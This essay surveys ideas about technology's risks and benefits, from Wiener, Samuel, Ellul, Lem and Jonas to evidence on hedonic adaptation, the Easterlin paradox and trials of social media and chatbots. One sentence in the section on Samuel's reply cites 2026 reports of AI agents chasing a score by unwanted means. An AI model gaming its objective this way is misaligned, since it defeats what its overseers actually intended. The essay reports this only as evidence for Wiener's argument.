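An off switch lets an operator act faster, but he may still not know when to press it. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Wiener suggested that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

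Nuclear weapons are a better example of excessive speed than the bottle factory, whose owner had six months and only had to look in his warehouse. Hong writes that an American president would have had two or three hours before bombers passed the point of no return. With missiles he had a few minutes to decide, and nobody could call a missile back. Yet he needed as long as ever to find out whether a warning was false.

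Wiener considered two safeguards, manual control and failsafe design. He would certainly have wanted a manual control on the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells. Failsafe design makes a device break down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. He thought it useful but insufficient, since engineers can apply it only to dangers they have already recognised. He argued that where nobody will be able to interfere later, people have to be sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

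### Samuel's reply

Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* prints the central passage. A machine, Samuel wrote, "is not a genie". It does not work by magic, it has no will, and nothing comes out of it that was not put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are those its programmer specified, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

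Wiener had invited this reply by comparing intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up managing his Roman master, and by writing that the machine dominance Butler had foretold was coming nearer. The slave manages his master because he has wishes of his own, and Samuel's checkers program has none. Samuel would have refuted Wiener if Wiener's argument required machines to want power.

Wiener's argument does not require a machine to have a will. The owner of the bottle factory put in the goal of maximum output and got maximum output, consistent with Samuel's rule, but still went bankrupt. Samuel treats what a programmer intends and what he specifies as the same thing, but they are the same only if he has specified everything he cares about, which Wiener doubted. Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions further weakens his case, because a program that works out its own intermediate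 steps may arrive at one that the programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of it. Reports from 2026 of AI agents pursuing a score by means that nobody had asked for or wanted support Wiener on this point, whether or not the agents have anything like a will.

"Put in" is also ambiguous. A person can accept the axioms of geometry without knowing all the theorems that follow from them. Similarly, the weights in the checkers program followed from rules that a programmer had written, but his loss to the program shows that he could not foresee how it would play.

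Samuel's reply is stronger on blame. Wiener worried about people he called gadget worshippers, who like to hand dangerous decisions to a seemingly objective device they do not understand. If all the intentions in a machine are human, an official cannot excuse himself by blaming the machine. Wiener agreed, and had written in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that the danger to society came from what people make of the machine.

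Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) still held this view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he commented on a calmer paper Wiener had written in 1952 and judged the later fears "largely unjustified". He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see how much good computers would do.

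Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981, and no machine had started a nuclear war. But Samuel said in the same comments that the computer's principal application had turned out to be storing and processing information. Success at that is weak evidence about machines that make decisions. He also explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain severely limited. Samuel added that this expectation had proved wrong, and that engineers were now promising a million circuit elements on a square centimetre of silicon. If Wiener's calm depended on those limits, he had good reason to worry as they disappeared.

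### Ellul on efficiency as the only standard

Wiener thought a machine could be made of people. An army, a corporation or a government bureau can use them as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, and can pursue the wrong goal as literally as the monkey's paw grants wishes. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant theologian, made such systems the subject of *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954 and in English ten years later. He used "technique" to mean all the methods that people have worked out rationally and made as efficient as they can, whether in factories, hospitals, advertising or the police.

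Ellul argued that technique leaves people less and less to decide. Once they can measure which method is more efficient, they no longer have a choice between methods. A manager who finds that one of two furnaces produces more steel from a ton of coal will use that one. Ellul thought people also lose the choice of whether to use a method at all. He wrote that once surgeons can perform an operation that used to be impossible, it is no longer an object of choice. Each new technique creates problems that people solve with further techniques, as cars led to traffic lights and parking meters, so the system grows without anyone directing it. People who judge methods by another standard, such as beauty or tradition, lose ground to rivals who judge by efficiency. In a line that Hong quotes, Ellul concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy".

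He was describing how societies tend to behave, not a law of nature. He allowed that the tendency might fail if enough people became aware of it and insisted on their freedom.

The obvious objection is that people and institutions choose technologies, and they cannot do so by efficiency alone. Efficiency is a ratio, so someone has to decide which quantities to compare. The manager's furnace may produce more steel per ton of coal but also emit more smoke per ton of steel or burn more workers. Steel per ton of coal can settle the choice only after someone has decided to judge furnaces by their coal use.

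Governments have turned down things that engineers could build. In 1971 the United States Senate voted to stop paying for a supersonic airliner, after long arguments about its cost, noise and effect on the atmosphere. Britain and France knew about the same problems and built Concorde anyway, largely for national prestige and to honor their agreement with each other. Efficiency is a particularly poor explanation for their decision, since Concorde never earned back its development cost.

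Ellul could reply that the Senate relied on economic forecasts and noise measurements, which are techniques too. But if both building an aircraft and refusing to build it count as victories for technique, no event could count against his theory. A narrower claim survives this objection, namely that competition can make a technique hard to refuse, as Butler had already noticed, and sometimes so hard that there is barely a choice. The nuclear powers that signed the 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere gave up something they were able to do, but they kept testing underground because none of them wanted to fall behind. The room for choice varies from case to case, and Ellul's general theory gives no way to measure it.

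### Lem's evolution of technology and Kołakowski's review

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem also thought that technology develops without anyone in charge, but he was more curious about this than alarmed. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he asks what people could one day make if knowledge keeps growing.

Lem compared technology with biological evolution in more detail than Butler had. A new type of machine usually begins as a clumsy variant of an old one. The first cars looked like carriages without horses, just as the first land vertebrates looked like slightly altered fish. The new type then improves, branches into many forms and displaces older types. Organisms and societies both try to stay stable in changing surroundings, and Lem thought that technologies do for a society some of what organs do for a body. Technologies serve goals that a society has set, but they also have results that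 nobody intended at the start, such as the suburbs that cars helped create.

Lem was just as interested in how technology differs from biological evolution. Natural selection can only modify what already exists, whereas an engineer can discard a design and start again, or borrow an idea from an unrelated field. People are also morally answerable for what they build, whereas natural selection is neither kind nor cruel. But being answerable for each invention does not give the whole process a moral aim. Lem doubted that people could supply one from outside, because technology changes the wishes and moral standards by which they judge it. Reliable contraception, for instance, changed what many people believed about sex and marriage, and they then judged contraception by their new beliefs. Lem asked whether people direct technology or it directs them, and, if people do direct it, where their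 wishes come from.

If Lem is right, nothing guarantees a good outcome, but a process without a moral aim can still produce vaccines, because people want them and will pay for them. Standards also aren't worthless just because technology has influenced them. Anaesthetics probably made people less willing to tolerate pain, and few would say this corrupted their judgement.

Lem argued that if science kept growing exponentially, it would eventually need more scientists than there are people. He proposed "breeding" theories automatically, through a selection process that kept accurate ones as evolution keeps well-adapted organisms. He also described "phantomatics", machines that would feed artificial signals to all of a person's senses and respond to everything they did, so that they could not tell the illusion from reality.

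Leszek Kołakowski, then a philosopher in Warsaw, reviewed the book in the monthly *Twórczość* under the title "Information and Utopia". English readers know the review mainly through the reply by Lem, whom it criticised. By Lem's account, Kołakowski used "utopia" to mean speculation, above all about phantomatics, that presented something close to a fairy tale as a prospect for engineers, rather than a promise that everyone would be happy. He also objected to the faith in science behind this speculation, which seemed to leave philosophy with no questions of its own. A person could be utopian in this sense, believing that technology will be able to do nearly anything, and still hold the tragic standpoint about the results.

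Lem waited almost thirty years to answer. In "Thirty Years Later", an essay of the early 1990s, he compared his old pages on phantomatics with reports of the headsets and sensor gloves that engineers were developing as "virtual reality", and claimed that events had vindicated him. He had a good but incomplete case on feasibility, because he had predicted an illusion that nobody could detect, and people who wear a headset know that they are wearing it. The philosophical complaint still stands, because building a machine that could give anyone any experience would not settle whether experiences are all that matters in a life, and would give people more need to ask.

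### Bloch's hope and Jonas's responsibility

Ernst Bloch, a German Marxist, was utopian in the fuller sense, since he believed that humanity could reach a good world and that technology would help. In *The Principle of Hope*, published in three volumes between 1954 and 1959, he examined daydreams, fairy tales, buildings and religions as signs of something that does "not yet" exist. He thought that human beings and nature are both unfinished, and that people can detect through hope what both might become. He distinguished "abstract" utopias, which are wishes with no way of coming true, from "concrete" ones, which grow out of tendencies already at work. For Bloch, these tendencies led above all to socialism. He wanted technology to work in alliance with nature and not merely exploit it. He also wrote that a few hundred pounds of uranium and thorium could make the Sahara disappear and turn Siberia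 and the Antarctic into a Riviera.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, replied to Bloch in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Its German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, plays on Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung*.

Jonas objected to Bloch's utopia partly on physical grounds. Even if fusion supplied unlimited energy, nearly all the energy people used would end up as heat, and the planet can get rid of only so much. Bloch expected people freed from toil to make their hobbies into their vocations. Jonas replied that a hobby gives pleasure partly because it is a break from necessary work, and that it would lose its spontaneity if it had to fill a whole life. He also rejected the "not yet", arguing that people have always been fully human, with all their greatness and baseness, and that a philosopher who treats them as rough drafts of a better humanity insults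 everyone who has lived so far.

Jonas's own theory starts from the growth of human power. Older moral rules dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, because people could do little to anyone else. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, so responsibility has to extend to them too. Jonas thought that Immanuel Kant's test, whether a person can consistently will that everyone act on the same principle, could not establish this responsibility. A generation might consistently prefer a short and brilliant existence with no descendants. He therefore added a duty to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

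Jonas's duty requires the "permanence" of "genuine" human life. A contented population like Huxley's would keep the species going but would not fulfil the duty, because Jonas valued humans as beings who can take responsibility. His model for the duty was a newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges anyone able to help. He did not base it on a right to be born, since someone who does not exist cannot have rights. But a newborn already exists, so to get from looking after existing children to ensuring that there will always be children, Jonas needs the further premise that it is good for responsible beings to exist. He tried to justify this premise with a theory of purposes in nature, which many philosophers do not accept. People who already agree that human extinction would be a disaster can accept the duty without the theory.

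To apply the duty, Jonas proposed that when the stakes are this high, people should give forecasts of disaster priority over forecasts of success. He had several reasons. A large change to a complicated system can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right. Evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes, while a technology introduced everywhere at once may not allow a second attempt. Technical projects also gather momentum, so people have much less freedom after the first step. Finally, nobody may risk what belongs to others without their consent, least of all the existence of humanity. Jonas thought a statesman may take enormous risks to save his country from destruction, but nobody may take such risks merely to make a tolerable world much better.

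The rule is easy to apply when doing nothing is safe. Suppose a scheme to warm the Arctic would bring great prosperity but has one chance in a thousand of making the Earth uninhabitable. Jonas would reject it, since people can live without a warmer Arctic. Most people would probably agree with him, including many who have no theory of nature's purposes.

Now suppose that doing nothing carries one chance in a hundred of the same disaster, and that the scheme would replace this danger with its own smaller one. A person who considers only the bad forecast about the scheme will refuse it and so accept ten times the risk. If they also consider the bad forecast about doing nothing, the rule forbids both options. Jonas's exception for averting the worst evils points to the right answer, but the comparison of probabilities justifies that answer, and his rule was meant to spare people from making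 such comparisons on uncertain evidence. The exception is also easy to abuse, since anyone who wants to do something dangerous can claim that it will prevent something worse.

The arms race shows how this happens. Hong reports that in 1960 nearly half of Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Although this "missile gap" turned out not to exist, President Kennedy's administration added 220 missiles to its plans and doubled its capacity to produce intercontinental ones. The Americans saw this as insurance against the worst case, but the Soviet government could see it as preparation for an attack, which was its own worst case. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy privately put the chance of nuclear war at one in five, while his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled putting it at one in fifty. Each government could have justified its weapons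 by giving priority to the pessimistic forecast.

Jonas's remark about momentum holds up better in these cases than the rule itself. If every course is dangerous and nobody knows the probabilities well, people have reason to prefer steps they can reverse. Synthetic fertiliser, for example, pollutes rivers and adds to global warming, but by common estimates nearly half the world's population eats food grown with it, so banning it at once would cause a famine that nobody could undo. A government can instead ask farmers to use somewhat less on the most heavily fertilised fields, and let them return to the old amount if the harvest falls.

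## Evidence on technology and happiness, 1971 to 2026

Jonas wrote mostly about what technology might destroy. By the time his book appeared, psychologists and economists had begun to measure what technology adds to people's happiness. Freud had doubted that it made people happier, but he had no surveys to draw on.

In *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971), the American psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people judge their circumstances against what they are used to. A pay rise feels good because the new salary is higher than the old one, but the pleasure soon fades as the new salary becomes ordinary. People who work to improve their lives are therefore like walkers on a treadmill, who keep moving but stay in the same place. Psychologists now call this *hedonic adaptation*, the return of felt happiness towards its earlier level after circumstances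 improve or worsen.

Suppose a woman's happiness depends only on the gap between her circumstances and the standard she judges them by, and that her standard closes half the gap every year. If her circumstances improve by 8 units and stay there, her happiness rises by 8 units at first, but only 4 remain after a year and 2 after two years. To keep the whole gain, she needs her circumstances to improve by another 4 units every year. For people like her, a steady stream of inventions could raise happiness permanently but a single invention could not, and a slowdown in progress would feel like a loss.

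### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman tested the idea with Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). They interviewed winners of the Illinois state lottery, people who lived in the same areas, and people recently paralysed in accidents. All three groups rated their present happiness from 0 to 5, along with the pleasure they took in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

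| Group | People | Present happiness | Pleasure in ordinary things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The winners were barely happier than the comparison group and enjoyed ordinary things less, as the theory predicts. But with 22 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a real advantage of half a point. They also could not tell whether the winners or the accident victims had returned to an earlier level of happiness, because nobody had measured either group beforehand. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, although their average was above the middle of the scale.

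People who retold the study often left this out. The psychologist Dan Gilbert told a lecture audience that lottery winners and paraplegics are equally happy a year after the event. Ten years later he admitted that he had misstated the facts, as Collins relates in *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?* A larger study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), has since cast doubt on the claim about lottery winners too. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players five to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than players who had won less, and the difference did not shrink with time. The effect on day-to-day happiness was much smaller.

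Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, are better suited to the question because they survey people both before and after the event. The psychologist Richard Lucas used panel data to follow 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled during the surveys. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), he reported that their satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. A fall of this size would take a person from the middle of the population to between the 34th and the 10th percentile. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) analysed British panel data differently and estimated that people recover roughly a third to a half of the loss. Neither result is consistent with complete adaptation. Lucas wrote that "adaptation is not inevitable"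 (quoted in *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*).

Unemployment also affects happiness, possibly for years. Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, so simply comparing workers with the unemployed can't show how much unemployment lowers happiness. *Job displacement and subjective well-being* describes studies of German panel data that addressed this problem by comparing each person's satisfaction at different times. One team also looked separately at workers whose companies had closed. Satisfaction still fell. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 East Germans of the same age for about twenty years. In all 16 surveys, those who had never been unemployed were the most satisfied, and those who had been unemployed repeatedly were the least. This was true even in 2016, when only 2 per cent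 of them had no job. The study compared different people, so temperament or lower earnings may explain part of the gap.

If adaptation varies this much, the benefits of technology should vary too. A polio vaccine spares people a loss from which many would never fully recover, while a quieter car may please its owner for a few months. A machine that puts people out of work could harm them even after they find new jobs.

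### Easterlin's paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin moved the question from individuals to countries in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) defends the modern version of his paradox, which holds that at any one time, richer people are happier on average than poorer people, and richer countries than poorer ones. Over the long run, however, countries whose economies grow faster don't become happier any faster. "Happiness" here means how people evaluate their lives in surveys, not how cheerful they feel at the moment.

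Most countries with long records have become happier, according to O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin on the most recent tests. This is consistent with Easterlin's claim that economic growth does not explain which countries became happier.

Social comparison could account for both parts of the paradox. If people judge their income by their neighbours', the rich will be happier than the poor at any moment, but growth that raises everyone's income together will make no one happier. Adaptation to higher incomes would also weaken the effect of growth. Growth can cause harm, such as pollution, congestion and lower trust between people, that cancels its benefits. Some economists think this harm then leads to more growth, because people buy things to make up for what they have lost, much as Freud's pessimist said that the telephone made up for the separation the railway had caused.

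In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Stevenson and Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox with larger datasets. They found that happiness rose with economic growth within countries, and found no income level above which richer countries stopped being happier. They inferred that absolute income clearly matters and that comparison with others matters less. Wolfers later argued, in Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again*, that Easterlin had only failed to establish a relationship between growth and life satisfaction, which does not show that none exists.

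Easterlin (2016) responded in *Paradox Lost?* that his critics had not isolated long-term trends. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers with the economy, so a few years of data will show a link between income and happiness even if decades of growth add nothing to happiness. O'Connor recommends using periods of at least ten years, and preferably a full business cycle. He and Easterlin also exclude 13 formerly communist countries where surveys began only after the old system had collapsed, and so recorded the recovery of income and happiness but not the earlier fall. Excluding countries where both rose makes it easier to find no relationship. O'Connor responds that even among these countries, happiness did not recover faster where the economy grew faster.

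O'Connor's summary of the size of the effect is less damaging to the case for growth than it sounds. By the largest estimate that he and Easterlin obtained from up to 123 countries, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. But that much extra growth would make a country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, so the estimate implies a gain of about 0.7 points each time income doubles. For comparison, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, estimate that doubling one person's income adds about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, other things being equal. If O'Connor's largest estimate were right, growth would be a good way of making people happier. The better argument for the paradox is that the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero, which is close to what Wolfers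 said.

Researchers also disagree about whether higher income makes people in poor countries happier. Oparina and colleagues used Gallup surveys from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019 and found that income raises happiness in low-income countries, both across countries and within them over time. In rich countries, income had no significant effect once they allowed for health and social support. O'Connor thinks such results capture mainly short-run changes. In his work with Easterlin, the long-run relationship between income and happiness was weaker in 71 less-developed countries than in developed ones, and it was statistically insignificant in both groups. Eleven years of survey data are too few to settle which of them is right about the next fifty years.

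Answers may also be hard to compare across decades. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) argue that people regularly reinterpret the scale. Suppose a man rates his life at 7 in 1960 and again in 1975, but in 1975 he also looks back and rates his life in 1960 at 5. If his memory is accurate, his life has improved by two points and his idea of what deserves a 7 has risen by the same amount. Prati and Senik built a model that makes this kind of comparison and applied it to archived American surveys. Their corrected estimates of American well-being rise substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, roughly in step with output, health and education.

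Their correction depends on memory, and people may remember the past as worse than it was because they like to believe they have made progress. Still, the possibility that people change how they use the numbers matters for the whole dispute. A man who answers 7 in both surveys may have adapted and feel no better than before, or he may feel better but use the numbers differently, so the survey doesn't measure the improvement.

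The Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* applies the Easterlin paradox to "progress studies", whose followers want to understand what has made lives better and get more of it. Some of them, including the economist Tyler Cowen, treat faster long-run growth as the main goal. That goal is sound only if growth improves people's lives in ways they keep noticing, or benefits them in ways surveys miss.

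### Income and daily feelings

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' emotional well-being rose with household income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to yes-or-no questions about how people had felt the day before. Matthew Killingsworth disagreed in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, usually three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale. Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000.

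Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) traced the plateau to the questions in the earlier survey. People with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers so often that the questions could not distinguish a contented person from a delighted one, so the survey in effect measured unhappiness. In the phone data, happiness levelled off above an income of $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. The paper suggested that money may not cure these people's remaining troubles, such as bereavement or depression. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

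The plateau for unhappy people may not be real either. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the three researchers had taken their threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data, and that their method allowed happiness to jump at that point. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found no strong evidence that it flattened below $200,000, and few people in the sample earned more than that. But he had to use grouped data because the original responses were not public.

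The curve is shallow, which these disputes about its shape can obscure. The correlation between income and average happiness was only 0.09. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, median happiness differed by about five points out of 100, or little more than one point for each doubling. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache. These figures compare different people at one time, so they don't show how much happier anyone would become with more money.

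### A model of comparison with others

A small equation makes it easier to see what these surveys can and cannot establish:

satisfaction = a + b ln(income) + c ln(income ÷ average income).

*ln* is the natural logarithm, which gives every doubling of income the same effect. *b* measures how much satisfaction people gain from income itself, and *c* measures how much they gain from having more than others. The constant *a* covers everything else. When one person's income doubles in a large population, the average barely moves, so that person's satisfaction changes by (b + c) × ln 2. When everyone's income doubles, each person's ratio to the average stays the same, so satisfaction changes by b × ln 2. The results below use two illustrative pairs of values for *b* and *c*, with ln 2 at about 0.69.

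| Change | b = 0, c = 0.4 | b = 0.3, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person's income doubles | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Everyone's income doubles | 0 | +0.21 |
| Everyone's income doubles except one person's | −0.28 for that person | −0.07 for that person |

Both columns give the same result for one person whose income doubles, and that result matches the estimate by Oparina and colleagues. A survey of individuals in one country at one time cannot show which column is right, because everyone in it faces the same national average. Yet growth has no benefit if b = 0, while if b = 0.3 it provides three-quarters of the benefit a person would get if only their own income rose.

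To separate *b* from *c*, researchers need people who have similar incomes but compare themselves with richer or poorer groups. In *Does Relative Income Matter?* (2009), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell used American surveys going back to 1972 and found that people were less happy when those they were likely to compare themselves with had higher incomes. They thought this helped explain why happiness in the United States and Germany had been flat for decades. In *Income and Well-Being* (2016), Yu and Chen studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher absolute income and higher relative income were both associated with less negative emotion, but only higher relative income was associated with more positive emotion. So *b* may be close to zero for joy and above zero for distress. For example, a poor family that gets a secure supply of food has less to fear, even if its neighbours get the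 same.

These studies have to assume whom people compare themselves with. An office worker may care more about a colleague's salary than about the county average, or may compare her home with those of strangers she sees online. Communication technology could therefore make people less satisfied with their income even if no one's income changes.

### What income and averages leave out

Income is a poor stand-in for technology. Nathan Rothschild was one of the richest men in the world, but he died in 1836 of an infection that a doctor today could probably treat with a cheap antibiotic. Statisticians try to allow for new and better products when they adjust incomes for inflation, but they cannot easily put a price on something that did not exist earlier. They also miss much of the value of things people get free, such as online maps. Countries can also grow richer for reasons that have little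 to do with new technology, such as an oil discovery or more people in paid work.

According to O'Connor, Easterlin held that life expectancy rose because medical and sanitary technologies spread, and that this did not depend on GDP. If he was right, his paradox is evidence against growth as a source of happiness, but not against clean water and vaccines. The link between technology and health also makes Oparina and colleagues' finding about rich countries harder to interpret, because they controlled for health before measuring the effect of income. If richer countries are happier partly because money buys better medicine, controlling for health removes a benefit that technology helped to produce.

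Average life satisfaction also misses gains in survival, because surveys only include the living. In a hypothetical village, 40 of every 100 children die before the age of five, and the 60 who grow up rate their lives at 6 out of 10. After vaccines and clean water arrive, 96 of every 100 grow up, and they also rate their lives at 6. The average is unchanged, although 36 more people are alive. These proportions are close to the world's child mortality in 1800 and today. The average could even fall if some of the people saved by medicine live with lasting illnesses.

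Average satisfaction leaves out the extra years people live, so some researchers multiply it by life expectancy. If satisfaction stays at 6 while life expectancy rises from 40 to 70 years, the product rises from 240 to 420. The calculation treats a life at 0 on the scale as no better or worse than no life at all, which survey respondents never agreed to. But any sensible way of counting the extra years will show an improvement. Condorcet expected people to live both longer and happier lives, and the case for longer lives is much stronger.

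### Agar's hedonic normalization

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people overestimate how happy technology will make their descendants. In *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good as we think* (2015), an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, he explains that people judge other periods by imagining themselves there. A New Yorker who pictures waking up on a 23rd-century starship imagines being thrilled, so she concludes that people in the 23rd century will be thrilled too, forgetting that they will have grown up with starships.

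Agar calls the missing step *hedonic normalization*, which he defines on his website as accepting as normal the technologies that exist as one grows up. Adaptation happens within a life, after something changes, whereas normalization happens while people are growing up, so the next generation may get no thrill from a technology even at first. An ancient Roman would have found a petrol car miraculous, a New Yorker today finds it boring, and Agar expects a 23rd-century resident of Cairo to find it primitive and filthy.

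The same mistake makes the past look worse than it felt. The streets of Pompeii were full of dung, rotting vegetables and flies, and a modern visitor would be miserable there. Agar thinks the Pompeians were much less bothered. A reader asked why they would then have wanted cleaner streets. Agar replied that people can be used to conditions without finding them perfect. He agrees that technological progress clearly makes things better, and claims only that people exaggerate how much.

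A person who expects a new technology to bring enormous happiness may accept a small chance of catastrophe to get it. Agar concludes that this gamble is worse than it looks if most of the expected happiness comes from imagining the technology from the viewpoint of someone who grew up without it. Jonas had argued that nobody may risk humanity's existence merely to improve a tolerable world, and Agar adds a reason to think the improvement would be smaller than its promoters believe.

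The argument works better for some inventions than for others. It is plausible for fast cars and clean streets, which people who grow up without them hardly miss, but much less plausible for anaesthetics. A child who grows up in a world without anaesthetics will still suffer when a surgeon cuts off his leg, however normal this seems to everyone he knows. Evidence that many people never fully adapt to disability also suggests that familiarity does not remove all suffering. The argument does not apply to people who would have died without a technology, because they could not have become used to lacking it. Normalization may also make progress hard to reverse, which fits Rousseau's remark that every new need is a chain. A generation that grew up with refrigerators, and has no other way of keeping food, would suffer more from losing them than its great-grandparents did from never having had them.

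### Trials of social media and smartphones

Experiments avoid many of the problems of comparing countries and decades, because researchers decide at random who uses a technology. When nearly everyone already has the technology, they usually pay some people to stop using it.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran a randomized trial for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would have to be paid to give up Facebook for four weeks just before the November 2018 elections, then randomly chose some of those who named a low enough price to do it. People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, and they spent more time with friends and family and watched more television. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news.

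*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports the effects on mood of a much larger trial, held before the 2020 election with around 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users. One group stayed off the platform for six weeks and the comparison group for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Given the number of participants, the effect is very probably real, but few of them would have noticed it.

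*Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being* (2025), by Noah Castelo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 467 people who agreed to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half began at once and the others waited two weeks, so the researchers could compare the two groups. The people who started first improved on all three measures in the title, and they reported spending more time outdoors, exercising and seeing people in person.

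The most quotable result, that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three measures, proves very little. If each measure were as likely to rise as to fall by chance, and they moved independently, 87.5 per cent of people would improve on at least one. The comparison with the people who waited is far better evidence, but only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for most of the two weeks, and all of them knew what the experiment was about. People who volunteer to give up the internet on their phones may report feeling better because they expect to.

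### Chatbots and loneliness

The results of chatbot trials vary with how long the trials last. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching videos. They also saw relief after daily sessions over a week. They took most of these measurements right after people had talked to the chatbot, so the results are better evidence of short-term relief than of a lasting reduction in loneliness.

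*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could compare kinds of chatbot but not show whether having one makes people lonelier.

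Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues came closer to separating enjoyment from benefit in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). In trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a language model internally to make it more or less relationship-seeking. People found the more relationship-seeking versions appealing at first, but over four weeks they enjoyed them less while becoming more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of regular use brought no detectable improvement in their psychological or social health. Parfit's imaginary drug, which people crave without enjoying, is a more extreme case. In the trials, enjoyment declined but did not disappear, and a month is too short to tell whether it would have kept falling.

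### When a whole society adopts a technology

All these trials change what a few people do while everyone else carries on as before. A person who leaves Facebook for a month still has friends who organise parties on it. If they had all left, they would have found another way to invite one another, and the month might have felt quite different. Similarly, someone who gives up her car for a month in a city built for drivers will learn little about living in a city that never had cars. Short trials also cannot show whether Agar is right, because that would take a generation. In a HuffPost article, he makes the related point that happier individuals "don't necessarily make a predictably happier society".

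An experiment can also understate a technology's benefit. Many people want a telephone mainly because other people have one, so an experiment that gave a telephone to a single villager would show hardly any benefit.

International surveys cover broad populations, but they don't randomly assign people to use the internet. Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski, in *A Multiverse Analysis of the Associations Between Internet Use and Well-Being* (2024), used surveys of 2.4 million people in 168 countries from 2006 to 2021. Researchers can analyse such data in many defensible ways, so they ran 33,792 different analyses. In about 85 per cent of these, people with internet access or use reported significantly higher well-being, and in fewer than 1 per cent they reported significantly lower well-being. People who can afford the internet, or who live in places that have it, are likely to be better off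 in other ways, and statistical adjustments can remove only the differences that the surveys measured. Even so, the results don't support the belief that the internet makes most people in the world miserable.

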